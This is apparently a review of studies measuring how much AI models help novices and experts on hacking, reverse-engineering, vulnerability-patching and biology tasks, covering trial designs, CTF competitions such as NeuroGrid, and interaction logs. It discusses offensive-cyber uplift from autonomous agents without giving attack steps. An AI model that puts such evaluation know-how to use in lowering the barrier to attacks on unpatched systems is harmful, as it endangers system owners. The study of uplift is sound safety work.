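RAND goes further and says it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". The follow-up supports this for systems that resemble the challenges and have no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues warn that AI may also be helping defenders, an effect that tests like theirs leave out, and they want future tests to include people who can detect and counter an attack.

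### Why a person with AI can do worse than the AI alone

People often get less out of a model than it can produce by itself, so a novice with an agent may do worse than the agent alone, even though the novice could leave it to work.

Zhang and colleagues found this on computer-based biology tasks. They recruited 57 biology novices and compared their performance with and without language models on eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Participants without the models could still search the web, but only through a view that excluded AI-generated answers. The 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds each worked in one condition, while the other ten alternated between the two.

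The study reports that AI access made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracy rates. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. If the 5% were exact, the interval would correspond to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with AI.

Models working alone often did even better than novices with AI. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 61% and 42%. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41%, about the same as the average model. Where the comparison uses the best model, it is a little unfair to the novices, who had several models to choose from and could not know in advance which would score highest.

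The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on less structured tasks. But the study used only 18 of these questions, so the gap amounts to about one question. A few participants had also found questions from this test online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

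One way for a person to lower the score is to reject correct answers. Suppose the model is right with probability *m*, the person rejects a right answer with probability *r*, and the person replaces a wrong answer with a right one with probability *c*. Their joint success rate is:

*m*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *m*)*c*

The person does worse than the model alone whenever *mr* is greater than (1 − *m*)*c*, where *m* is the share of answers the model gets right, *r* is the share of those right answers the person rejects, and *c* is the share of the model's errors the person fixes. If the model is right 60% of the time and a novice can fix 5% of its errors, roughly the accuracy that Zhang's novices achieved without AI, the novice will lower the score by rejecting more than about one right answer in 30. If the model is right 90% of the time, the limit falls to about one in 180, because the novice has fewer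 errors to fix and more right answers to reject by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues think this kind of under-reliance may partly explain their results. Of the participants with AI, 83% tried to verify its output, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but the study did not assign people to defer, so other differences between participants could explain this.

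The hacking competition had almost the opposite problem, because many participants were just relaying commands and output between the model and the computer, which slowed the work. They used the same three Claude models through a chat assistant and rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested. They usually ran a command at once and pasted back the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds. At that pace, 500 commands would take more than three hours, while an agent can move straight from one command to the next.

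Participants also gave the model too little information, most often pasting in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Those who reported more experience with AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less. An agent with the right tools can collect the missing information itself by reading files and error messages. The best agent, running Sonnet 4.5, scored enough points that it would have finished second among the human teams, at a cost of about $95. This comparison does not cleanly estimate how much the people held the models back, because the agents got three scored attempts and the teams did not, and because only 41 of the 95 competitors joined the study.

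A person with the right knowledge can improve the agent's results. The developers of the best agent went back to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help. In one, the agent kept trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its environment lacked. A reverse-engineering specialist told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look more widely through the code. With help, the agent solved two more challenges, which would have put it first. The developers did not also let it retry without help, so some of the gain could have come from the extra attempts. Even so, the specialist got the agent out of a loop that had used up its whole budget, and a novice may not have known how to do that.

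### The missing human arm

RAND's trial left open whether 2025 models lacked the ability to finish the harder challenges or participants could not draw that ability out. The follow-up agent runs show that a 2026 model in a good harness needs very little security knowledge from its user, at least on these targets. Such runs are also cheap enough to repeat whenever a new model comes out. But they do not measure uplift or set an upper limit on what a skilled person could do with the agent. According to Help Net Security, AISI noted when it tested autonomous agents on a hardened cyber range that a human steering them could improve the results.

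To complete the comparison, RAND would need novices who use the agent themselves. It could recruit people as it did for the original trial and randomly assign them to work without AI, with a 2026 model as a chatbot, or with the same model in Claude Code. Comparing the two AI arms would show how much the agent format helps. A fourth arm could receive Claude Code already installed, which would separate the difficulty of setting it up from that of using it. Researchers would also run the agent without a participant, using a fixed prompt and a fresh copy of the target each time.

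The trial could be fairly small if RAND is right. If 1 of 20 novices finished a hard challenge without AI and 16 of 20 finished with the agent, the uplift would be 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 55 to 95. If novices did much worse than the agent alone, researchers could use the session logs to find out whether they had failed to install it, directed it poorly or stopped it too soon.

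## Recording how analysts work with a model: two controlled experiments

To find out what a person and a model each contribute, researchers have to record the work as it happens. Basque, Doria and colleagues did this for reverse engineering in *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Attackers use it to find software flaws, and defenders use it to analyse malware.

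### The reverse-engineering experiment

Of the 48 participants, 24 described themselves as novices and 24 as experts. The experts reported six years of experience on average and the novices two. Each person analysed two CTF-style programs: a server that handles remote commands and an encrypted file manager. Each program had 26 functions (named blocks of code) and a little over 400 lines. Participants had to explain in writing how someone could read a protected file.

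The platform presented the two programs in random order and switched off the language model for one of them, chosen at random, so everyone worked once with the model and once without it. Participants used IDA Pro, a standard reverse-engineering tool. With the model on, they could right-click a function to get a summary, suggested names, documentation or a list of possible vulnerabilities, or type a question into a chat box. This was the "advice" level of supervision. Participants were not allowed to run the programs, and stopped when they were satisfied with their understanding.

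The software recorded which function each participant had open and for how long, along with their clicks, comments, renamed functions and variables, and queries to the model. It logged 1,517 queries over more than 109 hours of work.

Two researchers independently scored the 96 write-ups from 0 to 8. They gave one point for each of seven facts, such as the name of an encryption algorithm, and an eighth point for a fully correct solution. They gave identical marks to 82 write-ups. The main outcome was the "understanding rate", the score divided by the minutes spent.

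This measure favors people who stop early, although an attacker would usually prefer a complete solution. Someone who scores 4 points in 40 minutes has a rate of 0.10 points per minute, while someone who scores all 8 in 100 minutes has a rate of 0.08.

### Results for novices and experts

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the model and 0.07 with it, a gain of 98.55% when calculated from the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). The effect size of 0.38 appears to be Cliff's delta, a measure of how often values in one group exceed those in another. If so, a randomly chosen novice session with the model would have a higher scoring rate than one without it about 69% of the time. Experts' average rate rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

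The paper does not give separate scores and times for the two conditions, so it is unclear whether novices understood more with the model or just finished sooner. One passage gives novices' average score without the model as 3.12, which is also their average across all their write-ups, with and without the model. If that figure is right, the model did not raise their scores. More likely, the researchers mislabelled the overall average as the unaided one. The same passage also gives novices' unaided rate as 0.06, while the main comparison gives 0.04.

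EURECOM, one of the three institutions behind the study, says in its summary that novices with the model reached expert-level speed. It bases this on the lack of a significant difference between their rate and the experts'. But with 24 people in each group, such a test has only about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, and will often miss a smaller one.

It is also uncertain whether novices gained more than experts. The gain can easily be statistically significant in one group and not in the other even when the true gains are similar. A direct test would be to calculate each person's gain and compare the two groups' averages.

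### False leads

The vulnerability feature did the clearest harm. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow (a flaw in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory) after the model suggested it. They spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions in question.

People who used the feature more tended to score lower (effect size −0.35, p = 0.01). But it accounted for only 34 of the queries, and people who were already struggling may have been more likely to try it, so we cannot infer from the correlation how much harm the feature caused.

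Basque and colleagues found some kind of misunderstanding in 20 of the 96 write-ups, 10 by people working with the model and 10 by people working without it. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim in EURECOM's summary that participants pursued false leads from the model in about 20% of sessions. The model may have changed the errors people made without making errors more common.

### Why experts gained little

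A ceiling effect is an unlikely explanation, because experts averaged about 4.8 out of 8, so most had plenty of room to improve. The data cannot distinguish between three other explanations: the models were too weak, the form of assistance was wrong, or experts have less to gain from any model.

In the logs, the models suggested a correct name 85% of the time for the 13 functions that implemented well-known algorithms, compared with 66% for people. For the other 37 functions, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, which was not a significant difference. The models therefore did best on code that an expert could often recognise anyway. A stronger model might help more with unfamiliar code, but participants had only GPT-4o, the default, and a few other models of its generation. They also chose the model themselves, so comparing the models would partly mean comparing the people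 who chose them.

The form of assistance could matter just as much. Each right-click query gave the model only one function, but understanding a program often depends on how its functions work together. Participants could supply more context through the chat box, but they used it only 75 times. An agent that could read the whole program and test its own ideas might have helped experts more. Because everyone had the same interface, the study cannot show how much the form of assistance mattered.

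There is some evidence that expertise itself has an effect. With the model, experts were more than twice as fast on four functions that implemented standard algorithms, but took more than three times as long on two that contained custom code. EURECOM interprets this as experts putting the time they saved into the unfamiliar code and also spending time checking the model's output. It compares the result with a trial by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they could use AI. But the model's summaries of the custom code may instead have confused people, and the recorded times are not enough to tell confusion from careful study.

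A follow-up could separate these explanations by giving experts either an old or a new model, through either the right-click interface or an agent. If experts gained from the new model with both interfaces, the old models were probably the limit. If they gained only with the agent, the right-click interface was probably the limit. If they gained little in all four conditions, an effect of expertise would be more plausible. The researchers would need new programs, because Basque and colleagues published theirs and newer models may have been trained on them.

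### How a crossover design compares people with themselves

Basque and colleagues used a crossover design, in which each person works under both conditions. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan a longer crossover to test whether a model helps developers patch vulnerable code. They have published the design and results from a pilot with eight doctoral students, but not yet the main experiment, for which they want 60 freelance developers.

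After two practice tasks, each participant repairs four short Python programs, two by hand and two with a chatbot. Participants may search the web in both conditions. The main experiment will allow 30 minutes per program.

| Group | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | By hand | With model | By hand | With model |
| B | With model | By hand | With model | By hand |

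Suppose a fast developer takes 10 minutes by hand and 8 with the model, while a slow one takes 25 and 23. Their times differ by 15 minutes, but each saves 2 minutes with the model. Subtracting each person's time with the model from their time by hand removes their usual speed from the comparison.

Having each person work both with and without the model can make an experiment much more precise. Suppose people's usual times have a standard deviation of 12 minutes, and one person's times vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. With two separate groups of 30, the standard error of the measured time saving is √(2 × (12² + 6²)/30), or about 3.5 minutes. If 30 people each do one task by hand and one with the model, the standard error is √(2 × 6²/30), or about 1.5 minutes. Separate groups would need 300 people in total to match that.

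Basque and colleagues gave up much of this advantage by using statistical tests meant for comparing two separate groups of people. These tests are too cautious when the same person's two results are similar. A paired analysis might have strengthened the evidence for the novices' gain and detected one among experts.

### How learning and order can bias the result

If everyone works by hand first, as in Meta's early study of cyber uplift, the benefit of practice can look like help from the model. Having two groups alternate between working by hand and using the model, in opposite orders, corrects for this. Suppose practice makes each program take one minute less than the one before. Group A uses the model on programs 2 and 4, so its measured saving is a minute too large. Group B uses it on programs 1 and 3, so its saving is a minute too small. If the groups are equal in size, the errors cancel.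 If dropouts left 20 people in group A and 10 in group B, the average saving would still be about 20 seconds too large. Fatigue, a real possibility in a session of about three hours, would cause the opposite error.

Balanced assignment also keeps differences between tasks from distorting the result. In the reverse-engineering study, novices averaged 3.79 points on the server and 2.46 on the file manager. If, by chance, 16 of the 24 had been given the model for the server and the other 8 for the file manager, a model that helped nobody would have appeared to add about 0.44 points. Basque and colleagues assigned the model at random but do not say how evenly they split it between the two programs.

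Alternation cannot remove carryover, in which one condition affects how people perform in the next. Suppose the model saves 5 minutes, but people also learn a debugging habit from it that saves them 2 minutes when they later work by hand. The measured saving will then be only 3 minutes. Everyone in the patching experiment uses the model in a practice task, so carryover could affect all the scored work done by hand. Biolo and colleagues reduce the risk by choosing four programs that each need a different kind of repair, but participants could still carry over general habits.

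Drug trials often leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can clear the body. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) points out that this is often impractical in software studies because people would have to unlearn what they had learned. The paper reviews 67 crossover experiments and finds that only about 3% included carryover from one treatment to the next in the statistical analysis. It recommends a linear mixed model, which estimates the effect of the treatment along with the effects of order, carryover and differences between people.

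### Fake fixes in the patching pilot

Biolo and colleagues expected the model to make repairs faster but less secure. Their main concern was the "fake fix", a patch that passes the tests the developer can see but leaves the vulnerability in place. Participants could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked. When they submitted a patch, the platform also ran hidden tests for other ways of exploiting the same flaw. A patch counted as a fake fix if the program still worked properly but failed any of the security tests.

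The pilot used a single model, GPT-4o mini, and a limit of 20 minutes per program.

| Result | By hand | With model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 15.59 minutes | 13.82 minutes |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Passed all security tests | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Fake fixes | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ran out of time | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Both fake fixes came from people working by hand, the opposite of what Biolo and colleagues expected. This result is very weak evidence that the model prevents fake fixes, because two fake fixes distributed at random among the 32 attempts would both fall in the same condition about 48% of the time.

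Attempts with the model took less time on average, even though more of them ran out of time. If the researchers recorded each timeout as 20 minutes, the other attempts averaged about 9.0 minutes with the model and 13.6 by hand. The model may have made some repairs much quicker without helping people finish others, but eight participants are too few to establish this. Because many attempts reached the 20-minute limit, the researchers extended it to 30 minutes for the main experiment.

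Their planned analysis of fake fixes uses a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase with the model, so it could not distinguish a reduction from no effect. It also treats each attempt as independent, although each person makes several. A two-sided analysis that accounts for repeated attempts would avoid both problems. The researchers should also report fake fixes as a share of submitted patches, because someone who runs out of time cannot submit a fake fix.

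### What interaction logs add to a success rate

A log can show who first suggested the idea that solved a problem. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking competition in which a captured flag counted only if the team also submitted its conversations with the model or a record of the agent's actions. One team entered a run as fully autonomous, but the log showed that a person had told the agent which vulnerabilities to look for and how to exploit them. The organisers ruled the run invalid. If they had recorded only the success rate, they would have credited the agent with the whole solution.

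The log does not show whether the agent would have found the solution without the hint. To test this, researchers could restore the session to the moment before the hint and run the agent repeatedly, with and without the hint. If the agent succeeded in 15 of 20 runs with the hint and 3 of 20 without it, the hint was usually decisive. They could use the same method to test the help that a reverse-engineering specialist gave an agent in the university competition.

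Logs also show how much "human-in-the-loop" work can vary. Xi and colleagues used a language model to grade 48 conversations between competitors and chatbots:

| Who led the work | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The model led | 29 |
| The person gave direction but relied on the model to carry it out | 11 |
| The person and the model reasoned together | 7 |
| The person planned and used the model mainly for implementation | 1 |

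Conversations led by the model averaged fewer than two rounds, while those with shared reasoning averaged more than ten. Human reviewers agreed with the grades in 12 of the 15 conversations they checked, so the proportions are approximate.

The amount of supervision can also change during a session. In the university competition described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, lower-scoring teams gave the AI larger tasks as time went on, while higher-scoring teams often started by handing over whole challenges and then broke the work into smaller parts. Recording a single supervision level for the whole competition would miss this difference, so it makes sense to record one for each task.

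Participants' accounts are a poor substitute for logs. Before that competition, 41% of those surveyed expected to reject some of the AI's suggestions, but participants almost never rejected a command. They may have trusted the AI too much, or most of its commands may have been sensible. An expert would have to mark each suggestion as right or wrong to tell which.

Timestamps can separate active human time from time spent waiting for a model and show when people ask for help. Nine of the ten best performers in the reverse-engineering study made all their queries about a function on their first visit to it. Basque and colleagues conclude that models help most at the beginning. But people who quickly understand a function have less reason to ask more later, so their skill could explain both the early queries and the good results. Researchers could test the conclusion by telling a random half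 of participants to ask early.

Even detailed logs can miss part of the work. The reverse-engineering software recorded how long a function was open, but not whether anyone was reading it. A platform also cannot record help that people get elsewhere. In the patching pilot, one participant used a language model installed on their own computer instead of the supplied chatbot.

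## Baselines without random assignment: a hacking competition and a one-person study

Recruiting a control group is expensive, so researchers sometimes compare people who used AI with others who attempted the same tasks for their own reasons. RAND's random assignment made its two arms comparable at the start, but groups compared this way may have differed before anyone used a model. A hacking competition with more than a thousand teams and a study of a single novice both have this problem.

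### The NeuroGrid competition

Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, held the NeuroGrid competition in November 2025. Human-only teams and teams with AI agents had 72 hours to solve the same 36 challenges, which covered nine subject areas at four levels of difficulty. The company published its analysis in March 2026 as the *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*.

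The report calls NeuroGrid the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind, and Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* also describes the data as controlled. Both groups had the same challenges and time limit, but entrants chose which group to join, so the event can show how the two groups performed but not how much AI improved anyone's performance.

### How the denominator changes the result

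Of the 1,337 human-only teams that registered, 958 attempted a challenge and 441 solved at least one. Of the 156 AI teams, 120 attempted a challenge and 87 solved at least one. Among teams that solved at least one of the 36 challenges, AI teams solved 27% of them on average and human-only teams solved 16%. The approximate average for a wider group, such as all registered AI teams, is the matching percentage multiplied by the share of that group that solved at least one challenge.

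| Measure | Teams counted | With AI | Human-only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one challenge | All registered | 56% | 33% | 1.7 |
| Solved at least one challenge | Attempted a challenge | 72.5% | 46% | 1.6 |
| Average share of challenges solved | All registered | 15% | 5% | 2.9 |
| Average share of challenges solved | Attempted a challenge | 20% | 7% | 2.7 |
| Average share of challenges solved | Solved at least one | 27% | 16% | 1.7 |

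(Hack The Box prints 73.3% for the AI teams that attempted a challenge, but 87 out of 120 is 72.5%.)

Counting all registered teams includes many that never took part. Counting only teams that solved something selects them by their results, as comparing finishers' times did in RAND's trial. A weak team that solves its first challenge with AI's help joins the count and lowers the AI average, so the ratio of 1.7 could understate the gap. The teams that attempted a challenge are the most useful group for estimating how a team does once it starts work, although the figure depends on what counts as an attempt. If a team had to submit an answer to count, the figure would leave out teams that worked for hours and submitted nothing.

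The headline ratio of 3.2 also covers teams that attempted a challenge, but it is higher than the 2.7 in the table because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each of the 36 challenges and averaged them. For example, if half of each group solves one challenge, its ratio is 1. If 10% of AI teams and 1% of human-only teams solve a second, its ratio is 10. The average of the two ratios is 5.5, although the AI teams' overall solve rate of 30% is only about 1.2 times the human-only teams' 25.5%.

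Challenges that few people solved can therefore have a large effect on the average. Diemoeve, a human-only entrant, reports in *Neurogrid CTF* that only three players in that event solved a challenge about a bus-ticketing system. Three out of 958 is about 0.3%, so each AI team that solved it added about 2.7 to the challenge's ratio. Hack The Box chose this method to stop challenges with many participants from dominating the result. That aim is reasonable, but the method gives a few successes on an obscure challenge as much weight as hundreds on an easy one.

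A team's percentile rank also depends on which teams are counted. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) analysed an earlier contest between AI and human teams on the same platform. The best AI team finished in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, but in the top 13% of the 158 that solved anything.

A team's rank also depends on when the scoreboard is read. The robotics security company Alias Robotics entered its agent framework, CAI, in another 2025 competition with 8,129 teams. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that CAI ranked 22nd after three hours, when they stopped it, and 859th at the end. The early rank favours fast starters, and stopping early lowers a team's final rank.

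### Why the advantage narrowed at the top

The ratio in favour of AI teams fell from 3.2 among all active teams to 2.84 in the top 25%, 2.3 in the top 10% and 1.69 in the top 5%. Hack The Box labels these groups as career stages, from "early career" for all teams to "elite" for the top 5%, and concludes that experts gain less in solve rate. But it sorted the teams by final rank, not earlier experience. If AI lifted a team of beginners into the top 5%, Hack The Box would count them as elite.

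A ratio also has less room to grow when the baseline is high. If human-only teams solve 5% of a set of challenges, AI teams could solve up to 20 times as many, but if human-only teams solve 60%, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67. The choice of measure also affects whether the AI advantage appears to grow or shrink with difficulty. On the "very easy" challenges, AI teams solved 42.6% and the others 19.1%, a difference of 23.5 percentage points and a ratio of 2.2. On the "easy" ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, a smaller difference of 14.2 points but a higher ratio of 3.4. Hack The Box's finding that the AI advantage peaks at medium difficulty is also based on ratios, and a comparison in percentage points could put the peak elsewhere.

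The top 5% also includes few AI teams. If the company took the top 5% of each field separately, it compared about 48 human-only teams with six AI teams.

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. This comparison favours the human-only side, because the best of its 958 teams would usually beat the best of the 120 AI teams even if both groups were drawn from the same population. If AI made no difference and the entrants were otherwise alike, the overall winner would still be a human-only team 89% of the time (958 out of 1,078). Three challenges were not solved by any AI team, which is more informative because 120 teams had a chance to solve them.

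### Who chose to enter with AI

To enter an AI team, people had to get an agent working with the competition platform. Those who could do so probably had more technical skill, or more time to prepare, than casual entrants to the human-only event, in which more than half of the active teams solved nothing.

Self-selection of this kind could produce the whole gap. Suppose strong teams solve 40% of the challenges and weak teams 5%, whether or not they have AI. If strong teams make up 42% of the AI field and 7% of the human-only field, the two fields will solve on average about 20% and 7% of the challenges, the same rates that active teams achieved at NeuroGrid. The real proportions of strong teams are unknown.

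A later Hack The Box competition offers some evidence that strong teams are more likely to choose AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at the 2026 event had registered an agent, compared with 33 of the top 100. The agents may also have helped teams reach the top 25, though Hack The Box does not claim that they caused the higher ranks. At NeuroGrid, selection could also have worked in the opposite direction if experienced human players preferred to test themselves without AI.

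Motivation is another possible difference. 0ca (2025), whose agent finished fifth among the AI teams, reports in *Neurogrid CTF* that the top three would share $50,000 in AI credits. Alias Robotics, whose framework won the AI event, could also use the result to promote its product. An entrant with a product to advertise is likely to prepare more thoroughly and persist longer than someone who signs up for fun.

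Hack The Box also counts each team once, however many people or agents it had. In the human-only event, diemoeve competed alone and finished in the top four, while other teams may have had several members. On the AI side, 0ca first divided the challenges among six machines running in parallel. Comparing solves per person-hour would account for some of this difference, but Hack The Box would need to record team sizes and working hours.

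A human-only label is also hard to verify. The organisers of another competition, LakeCTF, acknowledge in *The no-LLM policy* that determined players can cheat, and say they will trust players not to. In rules for a later event, Hack The Box reserves the right to use activity data and unusual timing to check for automated solving, and may ask teams shortlisted for prizes to explain their solutions. Such checks would catch an agent working through dozens of challenges more easily than a person who occasionally asks a chatbot for a hint. If some human-only teams at NeuroGrid did use AI and it helped them, the published gap is too small.

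Hack The Box could reduce these problems by comparing AI teams with human-only teams of the same size that had similar results in earlier events. It would need to choose the measure of skill carefully, because matching teams on the number of competitions they had entered can miss relevant knowledge. In the university contest studied in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, eight of the ten highest-scoring study participants had attended no more than two previous competitions, and four of those eight were at their first, but most of them reported at least intermediate knowledge of the subject.

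### How much people steered the agents

The report says the AI teams worked with "human-in-the-loop oversight", while Hack The Box's press release says they "often" did. Neither says how many teams directed their agents step by step, how many offered hints and how many only started the software.

Supervision could vary even within one team. 0ca writes that the agent solved its challenges "without any manual intervention" and that the human role was to launch it, monitor it and encourage it to try new approaches when it gave up. But five of the 30 solutions that the same account lists by phase come under "Human-in-the-Loop", a phase in which 0ca worked more interactively with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the code editor Cursor. Encouragement is also a form of help, because it gives another attempt to an agent that has stopped. Unlike a hint about the solution, it requires no expertise, so it would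 be useful to record the two separately.

Without these records, a reader cannot tell whether the best AI team's 32 solutions reflect the ability of the agent alone or of specialists using it. Hack The Box's *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn't Dead* (2026) argues that organisers should ask where AI helped, how many wrong answers a team submitted, what it spent on computing and which tasks required expert intervention. Those answers would have made the NeuroGrid results much easier to interpret.

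### Speed and commercial interests

Hack The Box reports that AI teams in the top 5% solved challenges about 4.1 times as fast as their human-only counterparts, and that AI teams were 1.4 times as fast across all teams that solved each challenge. Help Net Security, summarising the same event, says that AI teams were marginally slower on average. Both statements could be true if they use different averages. The report uses median times, and a few very long sessions could raise the mean considerably while barely changing the median. Hack The Box adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. These comparisons also cover only teams that solved a challenge.

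The report advises companies to train staff to direct and check AI agents, and Hack The Box's business is training security staff. The report's conclusion that AI raises output but still needs skilled people suits that business, which is a reason to ask for team-level data but not to dismiss the counts. Alias Robotics, which has a different product, draws another conclusion from its own results. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that agents have largely solved this style of competition, and describe NeuroGrid as an event that their agent "dominated". The existing evidence is compatible with both accounts. The best AI team solved 32 challenges, which Alias Robotics emphasises, and missed four, which Hack The Box emphasises.

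### One novice and a borrowed baseline

Researchers who study a single participant can record much of the detail that is missing from NeuroGrid. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes how Schachner, then a computer science undergraduate, learned to attempt hacking challenges with CAI, the framework that later won NeuroGrid's AI event. She was new to hacking, having taken one university course in cybersecurity and never entered a hacking competition, but she had about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems.

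The study lasted almost a year. Schachner first practised with CAI on beginner challenges from one competition. She then attempted five challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge, mostly using CAI with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For comparison, she and Wachter surveyed 29 people who had attempted challenges from the same contest about how long they took and how many unsuccessful strategies they tried.

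| Challenge (stated difficulty) | People in the survey who tried it | Her time | Average time in the survey | Her percentile (higher is slower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | 18 | 7 hours | 1.8 hours | Slower than everyone |
| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | 7 | 1 hour | 0.8 hours | 75th |
| Nokia (easy) | 10 | 1 hour | 2.3 hours | 44th |
| KDF_Dream (medium) | 4 | 10 hours, unsolved | 3.3 hours | Slower than everyone |
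| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | 4 | 4 hours | 7.7 hours | 50th |

Schachner and Wachter conclude that her performance fell within the range of intermediate competitors on several challenges. This is accurate for three of the five, but the averages make her look faster than her ranks do. On 60-seconds-to-flag, her time was about half the average, but only three people reported times, which work out at 1, 4 and 18 hours. She was exactly in the middle, and the 18-hour time accounts for the high average.

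The times for KDF_Dream are even harder to compare, because they include people who gave up. Only one of the four people surveyed solved it, according to the overall success rate. According to the paper, the only expert in that group solved it in one hour, but the published responses appear to show that the expert stopped after an hour without solving it. Schachner's ten hours therefore show that she persisted longer than the others, not that she was slower to reach the answer.

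The survey respondents were not an unaided baseline either. Only 31% said they had no experience using AI for this kind of work. The survey had no question about whether they had used it on these challenges, so some may have done well because a chatbot helped them. They also estimated their times from memory, while Schachner kept logs as she worked. People who responded to the survey invitation on the contest's Discord server may have been more confident or more successful than those who ignored it.

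Schachner tried many more strategies than the survey average, including 20 on KDF_Dream, where the average was 2.3. She usually spent less time on each strategy, and the paper suggests that this rapid exploration could help novices learn to think strategically. But a short time per strategy can also result from trying mostly poor strategies, since someone who abandons 20 bad ideas in ten hours averages half an hour per idea. The logs would be more useful if an expert marked which strategies were sensible, given what Schachner knew when she tried them.

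### When the tool failed

On CorpoFeed, CAI could not correctly use a debugger, a program for inspecting other software as it runs, and Schachner had to calculate a value by hand before she could continue. She solved the challenge after seven hours and 19 unsuccessful strategies. The paper attributes part of the extra time to the manual work but does not report how long that step took.

A table of successes would show only a tick for CorpoFeed, and a reader could easily conclude that the AI had made this success possible for a novice. The log records that the person completed an essential step after the tool failed at it. CAI in that configuration might have failed alone, and a novice without her systems experience might not have known what to calculate. But the AI's explanations may have helped her understand the step well enough to do it. To find out, researchers could give other novices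 the same partial solution and failed tool, and compare how many complete the step with and without the explanations.

The failure also limits comparison with later agents. Schachner used version 0.5 of CAI with older models, while CAI's makers entered NeuroGrid with an improved system and their own model. As in RAND's follow-up, too much changed at once for the difference in results to measure the value of expertise.

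Schachner's written reflections add evidence about why a novice might start hacking. Before the study, she found hacking competitions intimidating and did not know where to begin. She said CAI gave her an overview of possible approaches, broke problems into smaller steps and increased her confidence. This combination of practical guidance and motivation resembles the "onboarding" uplift that RAND proposed. She reported that she could now do beginner tasks independently, but the study did not test this by giving her new challenges without AI.

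Her account needs some caution because she was both the participant and an author. Wachter, who supervised the bachelor's thesis on which the study is based, analysed the reflections. Alias Robotics gave them support and early access to CAI, and both had worked with the company on a guide to CAI. None of this makes the account false, but independent researchers observing several novices would provide a stronger test.

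### What each comparison can establish

NeuroGrid shows that people entering with agents in late 2025 solved most of these challenges at least once, and that active AI teams solved a larger share of them than active human-only teams. Estimating uplift from these results requires assuming that the two groups were equally skilled and motivated, and there is little evidence that they were. Having more than a thousand teams doesn't solve this problem, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from self-selection.

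Schachner's study can establish that one person with a technical background and no competition experience solved four of five challenges while using CAI. It can also show where the tool failed and what she did next, but it cannot show that she needed AI to solve the challenges. Some self-described beginners in the survey also solved CorpoFeed and Nokia, and she might have solved those two without CAI. With only one participant, the study also cannot show how much novices vary.

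A competition organiser could get closer to measuring uplift by holding a lottery. If 200 teams applied for free access to an agent, the organiser could give it to 100 at random and ask the other 100 to compete without AI. Promising those teams access afterwards would give them more reason to follow the rule. The organiser would then compare all 200 teams, including those that never attempted a challenge, because excluding inactive teams could bring back the selection problem. The platform could log every instruction to an agent, and a few novices in each group could keep detailed notes, as Schachner did. The difference between the groups would no longer depend on who had chosen to use AI, though the result would apply to teams willing to enter the lottery, who may be more enthusiastic about AI than most.

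## Counting time and cost: ARTEMIS and METR's fixed-task pilot

A success rate does not show how much work or money each success took. RAND's follow-up put the model fees for all its challenges at under $20 but did not price the researchers' time. Leaving out a cost like this can reverse a comparison between people and AI, so researchers need to decide beforehand which hours and bills to count.

### Four kinds of time

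Suppose someone spends two hours installing an agent. The next day at 6 p.m., they take 10 minutes to give it a goal. The agent works for six hours with three copies of the model running at once. At 9 a.m. the following morning, the person spends 20 minutes checking the result.

| Kind of time | What it counts | In this invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Everything from the start of the task to the end, including nights and breaks | 15 hours 20 minutes |
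| Active human time | The hours a person spends working on the task | 30 minutes |
| Model running time | The hours the model works, added up across parallel copies | 18 hours |
| Set-up time | Work done before the task starts, such as installing or building the agent | 2 hours |

If the same job takes eight hours of continuous work by hand, using the agent cuts active human time by a factor of 16 but roughly doubles clock time. Active human time limits how many targets one attacker can handle, while clock time limits how long defenders have to notice the attack.

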